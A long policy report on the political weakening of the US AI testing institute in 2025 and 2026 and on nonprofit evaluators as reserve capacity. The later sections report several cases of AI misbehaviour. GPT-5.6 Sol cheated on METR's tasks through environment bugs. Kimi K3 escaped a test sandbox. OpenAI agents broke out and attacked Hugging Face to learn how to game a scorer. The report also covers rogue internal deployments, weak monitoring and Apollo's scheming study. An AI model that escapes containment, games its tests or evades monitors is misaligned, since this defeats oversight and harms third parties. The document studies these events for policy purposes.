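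Lewis also studied how an agency's design affects its survival. *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), which he wrote with William Howell, examined 425 agencies established between 1946 and 1995. Those created by presidents and their officials alone were much less insulated from presidential control than those created by legislation. Agencies are insulated by features such as a place outside the cabinet departments, a governing commission, or fixed terms for leaders. In later work, including *Presidents and the Politics of Agency Design* (2003), Lewis found that insulated agencies last longer.

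These results suggest that a unit created by executive action is more vulnerable when the presidency changes hands. But an agency with a protective statute usually had enough supporters in Congress to pass one, and their support may be the reason it survives. Lewis could adjust for some political conditions, but nobody assigns statutes to agencies at random. The survival advantage therefore probably overstates how much a statute would protect a unit without such support.

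These numbers apply even less well to the US institute. It is an office within NIST, an agency within a department, and the studies mostly cover larger and more visible bodies. Offices at its level are created and closed in reorganizations that few outsiders notice. That makes them easier to close, although a small office may also escape attention. The direction of Lewis's findings probably still holds, but the 62% figure can't be used as a forecast for the institute.

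A more basic mismatch is that these studies record only whether an agency ended. They would count the institute as surviving throughout 2025 and 2026, and they would not show whether a testing unit had lost the ability to publish.

### An office with a statute and no money

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) shows how little protection a statute alone can give an agency. Congress created it in 1972 to give members independent analysis of technical questions. Its board of six senators and six representatives was divided equally between the parties.

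Republicans won both houses in November 1994 and looked for savings in Congress's own budget. They ended funding for the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), roughly $20 million a year, and it closed in September 1995 after producing about 750 studies. Congress never repealed OTA's founding law, which still provides for a board, a director and a list of duties. In 2019 a House committee proposed $6 million to reopen the office, but the money was dropped in negotiations with the Senate. Some of the work has since moved to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency.

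Because of the statute, Congress could revive OTA with a single line in a spending bill. It has not done so in more than thirty years, and the original staff are long gone.

OTA belonged to Congress, so its closure shows what can happen when Congress stops funding its own agency. For the US institute, the executive is the more likely threat, so the US Agency for International Development (USAID) is a better comparison. A 1998 law recognised USAID as a separate agency. In 2025 the administration cancelled most of its programmes, dismissed nearly all its staff and moved what remained into the State Department by 1 July, although Congress had not repealed the law. Supporters sued, but the agency was gone long before the courts could settle much. A statute would give supporters of a testing unit grounds to sue too, but the unit could lose its experts while the case was in court.

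### What the codification bills contain

Four proposals from 2026 would write the institute into law. The main one is the AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, from Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A dash in the table means published accounts of the draft give no detail.

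| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Future of AI Innovation Act | Great American AI Act | American Leadership in AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Obernolte | Senators Young and Cantwell | Obernolte and Trahan | Lieu |
| Main duties | Test American and foreign models; assess security | Develop voluntary best practices and testing methods | Existing work, plus licensing private auditors | Measurement research, evaluations, best practices |
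| Head | Director chosen by the Commerce Secretary | NIST's director | – | NIST's director or a designee |
| Funding limit | $20m a year, 2027 to 2032 | No sum in the section creating the center | $100m | $10m for 2027 |
| Location | NIST, with an optional study of a move | NIST | Commerce, outside NIST | NIST |
| Duty to publish evaluations | None | None | – | None |
| Expiry | Five years after enactment | None in that section | – | Six years after enactment |

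The committee worked from the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which would give the Commerce Secretary 60 days to set up a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" within NIST and three months to appoint a suitably experienced director. The director would have no fixed term and no protection against dismissal.

Some of the duties go beyond the institute's current ones. The director would set up a process for voluntary agreements covering both classified and unclassified evaluations, while the institute now leads only unclassified ones. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process it convenes on AI policy, and the director could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. The center could also hire up to 15 technical experts outside the usual civil service rules, at salaries up to the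 vice president's.

Other clauses restrict the center. It could not regulate anyone or publish information from a developer without that developer's consent, and no government body could use such information to regulate the company's related activities. The director would decide whether to publish evaluations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), as it stood nine days before the markup, included a duty to publish standards, guidelines and best practices, but the substitute dropped it. Neither version required the publication of test results.

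The U.S. Senate's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) describes a different kind of center, whose mission would be to help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices. It would assess AI systems using public or voluntarily provided information, publish some security tools and guidelines, and consult a consortium of companies, researchers and civil society every quarter. Under a confidentiality clause, only the center and the company concerned could see material that the company marked as confidential, and other agencies would get aggregated information with identities removed. This clause could do real damage because, read strictly, it would stop testers from showing an intelligence agency the confidential details behind a worrying result.

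Representative Ted Lieu's *American Leadership in AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) is the least ambitious proposal on funding but has the best clause on integrity. It would let staff, outside researchers and members of the public report violations of scientific integrity policy confidentially and anonymously. An employee who saw an official alter a finding would have somewhere to complain, though the clause would not force anyone to publish a report.

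The Great American AI Act goes furthest. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released it as a draft in June. Its most disputed part would override state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Transformer reported that the draft would move the institute out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. It also reported that some lawmakers had considered the departments of Energy, War or State instead, because Commerce's job of promoting growth can conflict with safety testing. The override was too broad for most Democrats, so the sponsors began trying to pass other parts of the draft as separate bills.

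### Why the limit is $20 million

An authorization caps what Congress is expected to spend, but the money has to come from an appropriation. Obernolte wanted $100 million a year for H.R. 9363. According to Transformer, a procedural rule keeps introduced bills from authorizing more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, which in this case was $20 million. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient".

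Accounts of the markup differ slightly. Transformer's sources said the rule stopped amendments for more money before anyone formally introduced them. Roll Call reported that Obernolte offered and then withdrew two amendments, one for $100 million and another to remove the cap on expert hires. Roll Call's account of the session is probably right, because it quoted him there. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress, which fits both accounts.

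The president has requested at least $27 million for the institute in 2027, which is more than the bill meant to strengthen it would authorize. House rules allow members to object to appropriations that exceed an authorization. The House often waives those rules, but the limit would still give opponents of a larger budget an argument they currently lack.

### After the November elections

None of the four proposals appears to have reached a floor vote. By mid-September, Everett and Gold judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026) that the chance to act before the midterms was essentially gone, although a few senators were still trying. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) said that Congress had no consensus and the president opposed regulation.

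Democrats then won both houses and take control in January 2027. The current Congress ends on 3 January, and any bill it hasn't passed expires with it. Unless H.R. 9363 is added to a year-end package in the next four weeks, its supporters will have to reintroduce it and start again in committee. In 2024, during the previous Congress, House and Senate committees each approved a bill to codify the institute, but both bills expired less than three weeks before Trump took office.

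The elections probably help codification itself. Democrats on the Science Committee voted for H.R. 9363 along with the Republicans, and they will now chair the committee. Their party will also run the House Appropriations Committee, so the $20 million ceiling could rise. Trump would still have to sign any bill, but he seems unlikely to veto this one, because it is narrow and gives the institute no regulatory power, and he has already asked for a larger budget for the institute.

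A bigger danger is that leaders will attach codification to a broad AI law. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the election result had made strong AI legislation much more likely. An uncontroversial provision about a small office could wait for years while negotiators settle state preemption and the duties of developers. The Great American AI Act's override of state laws looks harder to pass in a Democratic House than it did in June, so the bill's $100 million and the office's move out of NIST would be more likely to pass on their own.

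### What a statute would have changed

If Congress had passed the text of H.R. 9363 in 2024, Lutnick could not lawfully have closed the institute in 2025, or moved the whole unit out of NIST, without going back to Congress. He did neither, so the main legal protection would have gone unused. But some testers might have stayed during the weeks when people expected mass dismissals, because they would have known that the unit had a legal right to exist.

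If enacted, the bill would not have protected the jobs of the institute's recent hires, because nothing in it exempts them from dismissal or exempts vacancies from a hiring freeze. It would not have blocked most of the June 2025 changes either, since the duties it lists include assessing foreign models and comparing American systems with those of adversaries. A secretary could have dropped the work on public safety and individual rights without violating any of its provisions.

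Fixing the name in statute would also have given little protection, because an administration can use another name without changing the law. The White House order of June 2026 assigns tasks to the "Secretary of War", while H.R. 9363, drafted the same month, uses the statutory title, "Secretary of Defense".

The bill would not have kept Collin Burns in the director's post, which he lost in April 2026 after four days, because an official whom the secretary appoints without a fixed term has no legal claim to stay. Burns's successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since doubled as acting director, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The bill's three-month deadline applies only to the first appointment, so it would not have forced anyone to fill the vacancy. The bill also would not have stopped the reported plan to move three senior officials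 to the White House, because it fixes where the center is but doesn't restrict where its staff work.

It is less clear whether H.R. 9363 would have prevented the order to stop publishing. The bill would leave the decision about each evaluation to the director, so an instruction from above would at least have conflicted with the wording of the law. But a director whom the secretary can dismiss at any time is unlikely to insist on that authority, and an acting director is even less likely to. A duty to publish a summary of each evaluation by a set date, with exceptions for classified or commercially confidential details, would have left much less room for such an order. None of the three bills with published text contains such a duty.

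The bill's most useful clause might have been the one giving the director a right to attend interagency meetings on AI policy and to send written findings to the National Security Council. The institute seems to have had little influence when the administration blocked Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026, although its head reportedly received a briefing on the technology, according to Transformer. Under the bill, officials would have had the institute's findings when making such decisions, though they could have ignored them.

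Congress would also have received an annual report on the institute's budget, goals and staffing gaps. Publication stopped in June, but members began asking why only in August. An annual report might not have come any sooner, and the secretary would have written it, but it would have given committees a regular occasion to ask what was missing.

A stronger bill could copy features of the agencies that Lewis found to last longer, for example by giving the director a fixed term or placing the unit outside a cabinet department. Even these protections have become less reliable. In May 2025 the Supreme Court let Trump remove members of two independent boards while their lawsuits continued, although statutes protected them from dismissal without cause. H.R. 9363 would also expire five years after enactment, so a bill passed in 2027 would lapse in 2032, a presidential election year. The institute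 could then continue as it does now, for as long as the commerce secretary wanted it to.

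## Loss of independence through leadership, secrecy and White House control

The US institute kept its appropriation in 2026 and continued testing models. That year it also lost two leaders, officials reportedly told it to stop publishing its model reports, and the White House reportedly asked the institute's staff to answer to one of the president's own offices. Most of these steps left no public document, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from anonymous sources. The table therefore separates those sources' claims from what officials have signed, announced or confirmed.

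| Date in 2026 | On the record | From unnamed sources |
|---|---|---|
| April | Commerce names Chris Fall as director after first choosing Collin Burns | The White House forced Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic |
| May | Commerce deletes web text about testing agreements with three developers | – |
| 2 June | Executive Order 14409 assigns classified cyber testing to other agencies | – |
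| 9 June | A White House reply that neither confirms nor denies the halt | Officials told the institute to pause public reports on models |
| June | Commerce imposes export controls on Anthropic | The institute had little influence on the decision |
| 20 July | Fall resigns, and NIST's director becomes acting head | – |
| 12 October | – | Three senior officials will move to the White House |
| 8 November | – | Staff have received a request to report informally to a White House office |

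### Three heads in three months

Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic. In April, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had declared the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models. Officials asked Burns to resign after the White House realised he had worked at Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account summarised in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*.

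The Commerce Department gave a milder account. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that Burns was still being onboarded when the department selected Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction.

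The two versions differ on who made the decision and whether Burns had started the job. In both, the administration chose an expert on frontier models and dropped him almost at once. The Commerce version gives no reason. The Post's explanation seems more likely because his work history is the only reported motive and the timing fits the dispute, but the explanation rests on anonymous sources.

If the Post is right, the episode could affect more than one appointment. Most people with hands-on experience of frontier models got it at a few companies, so an administration that rules out former staff of whichever company it is fighting with will have fewer good candidates. The institute's remaining testers would also have reason to wonder how their superiors would react to a favorable finding about that company.

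Fall resigned on 20 July after three months as director. A Commerce official then told Axios that his appointment had always been temporary and that Arvind Raman, NIST's new director, had been reviewing candidates for several weeks. The department's April statement had called Fall "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit. Some members of Congress have since described him as ousted, but Axios reported only a resignation.

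Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, had taken charge of NIST three weeks earlier. He also became acting head of the institute, and the department said it expected to name a permanent director within weeks. The post was still vacant sixteen weeks later, on 8 November, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News.

It is hard to show that the vacancy at director harmed any particular test. The institute has strong technical leaders below that level, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher. The vacancy probably matters more in disputes with other officials, such as when another office wants to delay a report or borrow staff. An acting head who also runs NIST has less time to object and more to lose by doing so.

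### What the institute stopped publishing

In May, the Commerce Department removed the part of its website that described the institute's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It gave no explanation, according to Transformer. Testing continued, so the agreements had probably not ended.

On 9 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had directed the institute to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the details, all from unnamed sources. One of the officials who gave the instruction was Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who advises the president on cybersecurity. The institute could still test models internally and work with other agencies. When asked, a White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies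 contributed to the president's AI agenda.

Trump's order, signed a week earlier, does not direct the institute to stop publishing, but it moves some of the most sensitive testing elsewhere, since other agencies lead the new classified cyber benchmark and only have to consult NIST. The NSA's director decides which models the framework covers, and the text names nobody from NIST or the Commerce Department among the officials to consult on that decision. Assessments may go to AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the text makes no provision for telling the public.

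The lobbying firm BGR compared the signed order with a draft from May in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) and found that the Commerce Secretary's consulting role was a late addition. Without it, Commerce would have had no formal role. The other notable change shortened the testing window from up to 90 days to up to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14.

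Three days after the order, Trump signed a national security memorandum directing the defense, energy and intelligence chiefs to work with industry on securing advanced AI. That work could include joint testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commerce Department isn't listed for this task either.

The same analysis notes that the institute's first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, did not provide for public transparency. The institute had published reports because its leaders wanted to and nobody above them objected. When someone later objected, the institute could not cite a rule or contract that required publication.

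### What still came out

The Associated Press overstated the change when it wrote in November that the institute "has stopped publishing its research". In July, NIST posted *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint evaluation of a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model had come out on 16 July, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download it by 27 July.

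The assessment found that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. Neither Kimi K3 nor GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, achieved a full exploit on any of the testers' 41 software exploitation tasks, while leading American models did so on 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The institute also analyzed how American and Chinese models' cyber abilities had changed since early 2025.

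In October, the company Scale AI published a chemistry benchmark through a partnership with the institute, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). On 24 November, the institute asked for public comments on *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to uplift evaluations.

The institute still publishes methods, and it has published at least one evaluation of a Chinese model since the reported halt, but it seems to have stopped reporting on individual American models. The public had never received much of this reporting. The institute's December 2024 report on OpenAI's o1 was an early example, but its best-known evaluations since then have been of DeepSeek's models. The halt therefore blocked the practice at an early stage, just as the number of developers with agreements had grown to five.

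The July assessment included American models only for comparison with a Chinese one. The result on the 41 tasks can reassure people who worry about Chinese competition, but it also means that the leading American models are much better than the Chinese one at breaking into software. The assessment does not show how well the American models' safeguards hold.

### The export controls on Anthropic

In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent a letter imposing export controls on Anthropic, which led the company to take down its Mythos and Fable models. The government's own testing institute had tested the technology days earlier, but Transformer attributed the outcome to a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders.

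Accounts differ on how much influence Lutnick had. Transformer described a smaller role for him, while Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* put him first on its list of officials running AI policy. Axios also reported that Amazon had taken concerns about Anthropic's safety to Bessent, whose department does not directly oversee AI testing. Politico named seven officials who weighed in when the White House first discussed how to respond to Mythos, and none was from the institute. The following Monday, Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials.

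Bessent and Wiles later pressed Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access. According to *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* (Сизов, 2026), the department lifted the restrictions by the end of the month, after Lutnick said he was satisfied with the company's security plans.

Nearly all of this comes from unnamed officials, who tend to describe such struggles in their own favor. The testers' findings may have had more influence than the press could see. But without a published finding, nobody outside government can tell whether the evidence justified the ban, or whether the models had changed by the time it ended. The halt on reports and the institute's weak influence reinforced each other, because a published result would have given officials something to respond to.

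Transformer reported that the US institute also had only a peripheral role in the decisions to delay and then approve OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that the US institute found. This doesn't prove that the US institute found none, because developers choose what to publish and the institute may have shared its findings in confidence.

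Some signs point the other way. In July, Transformer cited reports that the institute would have a "crucial" part in the voluntary framework for testing models before release, and in October Reuters wrote that it had a role there. The size of that role is hard to judge. Order 14409 called for the framework by 1 August, but in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Outsiders therefore can't check which companies take part, who runs the tests, or what happens when a model does badly.

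### The move towards the White House

On 4 October, Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that the president had set up a group to direct AI policy. Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the group, which also includes Vice President JD Vance and Bessent.

Eight days later, The Information's report about the institute's staff said that three senior officials, whom it did not name, would answer to Cairncross and to Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited the same two men six months earlier to help manage the institute. That would have been around April, when Fall replaced Burns. If this is accurate, the White House had a share in running the institute well before the autumn, at the Commerce Secretary's invitation.

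In November, the Associated Press cited two former government officials who said the institute's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two sources requested anonymity to protect current staff. This looser arrangement could be the October plan under way, or a substitute for it. The White House did not answer the news agency's specific questions about the institute.

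An informal arrangement is harder to oversee than a formal transfer because Congress has no order to read and the Commerce Secretary remains responsible on paper for the institute's work. If someone at the White House asked a tester to soften a finding, there might be no record of the request at the White House or the Commerce Department.

On 23 November, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*, reported that Clayton would temporarily run the national cyber director's office while the nominee, Kirsten Davies, waits for Senate confirmation. This will put one of the two offices in the October plan under the country's intelligence chief. Clayton might take more interest in the institute's results than Cairncross did, but intelligence agencies have strong habits of secrecy.

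### The administration's reasons

The administration has a reasonable argument for some secrecy. A detailed report on a model's hacking ability could help an attacker choose a model and find gaps in its safeguards. Officials were reportedly worried that criminals or hostile states would use models such as Mythos for cyber attacks or biological weapons. Anthropic had the same worry, since it initially limited an early version of Mythos to about 40 organizations.

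But this argument doesn't explain which findings were published. The July assessment gave detailed cyber results for a model that its developer was about to release for anyone to download. If cyber findings were too dangerous to publish, these should have been among the first withheld, because nobody can recall or repair a model once thousands of people have copied it. Order 14409's classified process also covers only cyber abilities, while the reported halt applied to model reviews in general. A short summary could leave out the dangerous details, as the institute's earlier reports presumably did.

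The press account described a pause while the government carried out the order, whose testing provisions had a deadline of 1 August. But three months after that date, the Associated Press still described the reports as stopped.

The case for better coordination is stronger. In June, Axios reported that Bessent and Cairncross disagreed over how to respond to advanced models. Cairncross complained that the Treasury was too involved, while Bessent's allies complained that Cairncross lacked urgency. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that the institute was already doing. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order left agencies' roles in the technical work unclear. A White House official told The Information that trouble coordinating with Commerce was the reason for moving the institute's leaders closer to where decisions are made.

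That would address a weakness, since the institute's findings had little influence in June. However, the quarrel Axios described was partly between the Treasury and an office inside the White House, so the move would bring the institute closer to the dispute. The institute's director could also attend the meetings without the White House managing the institute's staff.

Some people also argue that being close to the president would give the institute more prominence and perhaps more money. Britain offers some support for this. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, is also the prime minister's AI adviser, and UK AISI has far more money than its American counterpart. In September 2025 it also got an interim director from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. UK AISI has continued to publish despite these ties, so closeness to power is compatible with public reporting as long as the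 people in power want the reports published.

There is less evidence for the funding argument in the United States. The administration had asked for a larger 2027 budget before the October plan emerged, and in November the institute still had $10 million a year. OpenAI, whose models the institute tests, has also asked policymakers to give the institute more money and support. This is encouraging, though a company may also prefer one cooperative federal office to fifty states' rules.

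### Letters from both parties

The first known objection from Congress came from a Republican, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina, who wrote to the White House officials Cairncross and Kratsios on 26 June about the reported halt (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He wrote within three weeks of the news, although the Associated Press dated Congress's questions to August. He only copied in Lutnick, who is formally in charge of the institute. This fits the later report that Cairncross and Kratsios had been helping to manage it since the spring.

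Budd did not challenge the classified process. He called the NSA's expertise critical and accepted that leading models could create serious security problems. He argued that public findings help other researchers and companies test models, and that the institute's reports on DeepSeek had warned American businesses about unsafe Chinese software. He asked the administration to let the institute work alongside the NSA and to allow publication "to the extent possible".

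Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House committee that studies competition with the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick for the specific justification for the leadership changes, the deleted web text and the block on reports. His letter, which the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats (2026) published on 13 August, set a deadline of 1 September for answers.

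Khanna's most specific complaint, which cited press reports, was that the institute's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer included findings on Communist Party talking points. The president's own AI Action Plan had called for the institute to publish such findings as appropriate. Khanna also mentioned that Kimi K3 had escaped from a testing environment in August and reached the open internet, and argued that the institute needed a leader at such a time.

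He weakens the case in his letter by saying that the White House ousted both Burns and Fall, which goes beyond the evidence on Fall.

Both men focused mostly on Chinese models. This is politically useful because a Republican can object without attacking the president's policy, and a Democrat can cite the president's own plan against him. It may also help explain why an evaluation of a Chinese model still appeared in July. Reports on American models have fewer obvious defenders in Congress, although Khanna's first question covers them.

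Neither letter could force a reply, because a single senator has no power to demand documents and the senior member of a committee's minority can't issue a subpoena alone. Democrats will chair the committees from January 2027, so the next request for the same information could be harder to ignore.

### Which safeguards would have worked

A fixed term for the director would have done little in 2026. It would not have stopped Fall from resigning. If the Commerce Department's account is right, Burns had not fully taken up the job, so his term might not have begun. If the Post's account is right, a term would have protected him only if the law also limited the grounds for dismissal. The FBI director has a ten-year term, but Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his.

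Federal law generally limits an acting official to 210 days in a vacant Senate-confirmed post. The limit doesn't apply to the institute's director, who doesn't need Senate confirmation. Even if it did, Raman could continue as acting director until mid-February 2027.

A legal duty to publish would have made the most difference, but its exceptions would need careful drafting. If the duty exempted classified work, an administration could avoid it by moving more tests into the process that Order 14409 created. A short compulsory notice for every released model would be harder to avoid. It could give the model's name, the testing dates, the kinds of risk covered, and whether the testers had enough time and access to finish. An attacker would learn almost nothing from the notice, but Congress and the public would know if testing had stopped or become superficial.

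A stronger duty might reduce the institute's access, because developers share unreleased models voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic have described UK AISI's findings in their own safety documents, so they evidently tolerate some publicity. But both reportedly refused to give UK AISI new models in September, and a law requiring full reports could make such refusals more common. This is another reason to start by requiring only a short notice.

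Reports to Congress would avoid the secrecy problem because committees can receive classified material. A better rule than the yearly report in H.R. 9363 would require a notice within about two weeks whenever anyone suspends publication or reassigns senior staff, and another if the director's post is empty for 90 days. Under that rule, Congress would have heard about the halt in June and the vacancy in October. The institute's head or chief scientist should send the notices, because a secretary reporting on his own interference would have reason to say little. If committees also received test findings at the same time as the White House, officials would find it harder to change the findings unnoticed.

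A notice rule did not protect inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, from dismissal. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before removing one. In January 2025, Trump dismissed about 17 without giving that notice. A federal judge ruled that September that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. Inspectors general have far more legal protection and support in Congress than a small testing office inside NIST.

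## Nonprofit evaluators as reserve capacity

Legal safeguards inside the government work only if an administration obeys them or courts act before the staff have scattered. Another way to protect evaluation capacity is to keep some of it outside government, where no commerce secretary can dismiss the staff or stop them from publishing. Nonprofit evaluators already do much of the same kind of work as the US institute, and a funder can treat them as reserve capacity, meaning people and tools that remain if the government loses its own. They preserve technical skill well but are much weaker where secrets or legal powers are needed, and they see unreleased models only when the developers let them.

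### What survives outside government

Nonprofits tested frontier models before governments did. In March 2023, before the American or British institute existed, a small team at the Alignment Research Center, a California nonprofit, reported on its tests of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude. That December the team became a separate nonprofit called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research). The US institute later recruited the Alignment Research Center's founder, Paul Christiano. A government that had to rebuild its testing unit could also recruit from nonprofits.

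People are the most important part of this reserve, because the field changes every few months and evaluators fall behind unless they keep working in it. Software can't yet replace them. When METR asked AI models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

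Test sets and software are easier to keep, but they also become outdated. Models eventually solve even the hardest tasks, and questions lose their value once the answers leak into training data. A reserve therefore has to keep testing models in ordinary years, because an archive of old tests would do little to help a new agency.

Working relationships with developers also take time to build. Both sides have to agree on contracts and security, and the evaluators have to learn which internal records are worth requesting. If a government unit closed, developers that already worked with a nonprofit would at least still be used to giving outside evaluators access.

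Nonprofits also continue the public record of model evaluations. On 26 June 2026, less than three weeks after news that the US institute's public reports had been halted, METR published its evaluation of OpenAI's new GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the clearest case so far of a nonprofit reporting publicly when the institute no longer could.

### METR's staff, money and rules

METR studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out long tasks. Its site lists 25 technical and seven operations staff, besides its leaders and policy team. The US institute may be close to that size.

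METR is a tax-exempt charity. Impala Digital's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, a directory entry for grant-seekers, lists an operating budget of $8.2 million and revenue of $13.6 million in 2025, with no source providing half or more. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. This is seven times the US institute's yearly appropriation, although donors may pay it over several years.

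METR's named donors include the Audacious Project, a funding initiative at TED; the Pew, Packard and Sijbrandij foundations; Schmidt Sciences; individuals from the trading firm Jane Street; and UK AISI. A small part of METR's income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office on risks of losing control of AI. Governments, mostly foreign ones, therefore pay for some of this reserve capacity.

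METR takes no money from AI companies and no payment for evaluations. It now also refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies, although its founder, Barnes, previously described a policy of accepting them within limits in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*. METR still depends on the companies for large amounts of free model access, because running long agent tests at list prices would be expensive.

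### How METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. Its staff collect software tasks and record how long each one takes a skilled person. They run the model on the tasks repeatedly, then fit a curve that relates its chance of success, p, to the human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half. A time horizon of ten hours therefore means the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person ten hours, not that the model works for ten hours.

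For its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had access to the final model, a version of it without the usual guardrails, and the model's raw written reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a setup guide and answered questions about key safety claims. But the model cheated, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden shortcuts, more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic setup. METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how it counted those attempts.

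| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range where the tasks are reliable |

Few tasks in the set are very long, so a handful of runs can move the point where the curve crosses one half. METR said it did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It still concluded, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared, that the model would not fully automate AI research.

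That conclusion is weaker because METR's own measurement failed and part of the evidence came from the company under test. But readers can see exactly where the measurement failed. A government unit with the same tasks would have had the same problem, and the June halt might have prevented it from telling anyone.

### Assessments from inside the companies

Testing a finished model misses what happens during its development. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its first Frontier Risk Report, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they used them. METR concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large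 one from an active investigation or protected it against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

An assessment of this kind can cover several companies at once, and evaluators can repeat it on a schedule instead of waiting for a release. This assessment also relied on the companies' own answers. For part of the work, a METR researcher tested Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company. This test and a later one at OpenAI found weaknesses in how the companies monitored their internal agents.

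METR has also investigated an accident. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, to study the agents' behavior. Two METR staff and a Redwood researcher spent six days on OpenAI's premises, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw reasoning.

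The investigators identified 1,200 agents that had exchanged 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, the investigators found that the agents could already produce answers to the cybersecurity test and mainly wanted to learn how the scoring system worked so that they could fool it. Press accounts had said the agents were looking for the answers.

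The investigators finished this useful work within six weeks of the incident, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. Activity leading to the breach had begun in May. A body with its own legal authority would have chosen the dates itself.

### Apollo Research and SecureBio

Apollo Research, which began in London, looks for "scheming", where a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. In September 2025 it published a joint study with OpenAI of training meant to prevent this. The researchers trained the models o3 and o4-mini to reason about a rule against covert actions, then tested them in situations that the training had not included. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. The trained models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which may explain some of the improvement.

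Apollo is no longer a nonprofit. Until January 2026 it operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that houses a project and handles its money. Apollo Research (2026) then announced that it was moving into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. It argued that a nonprofit would struggle to meet growing demand for its work. The venture firm 50Y led its first investment round. A separate team now builds tools for monitoring AI agents.

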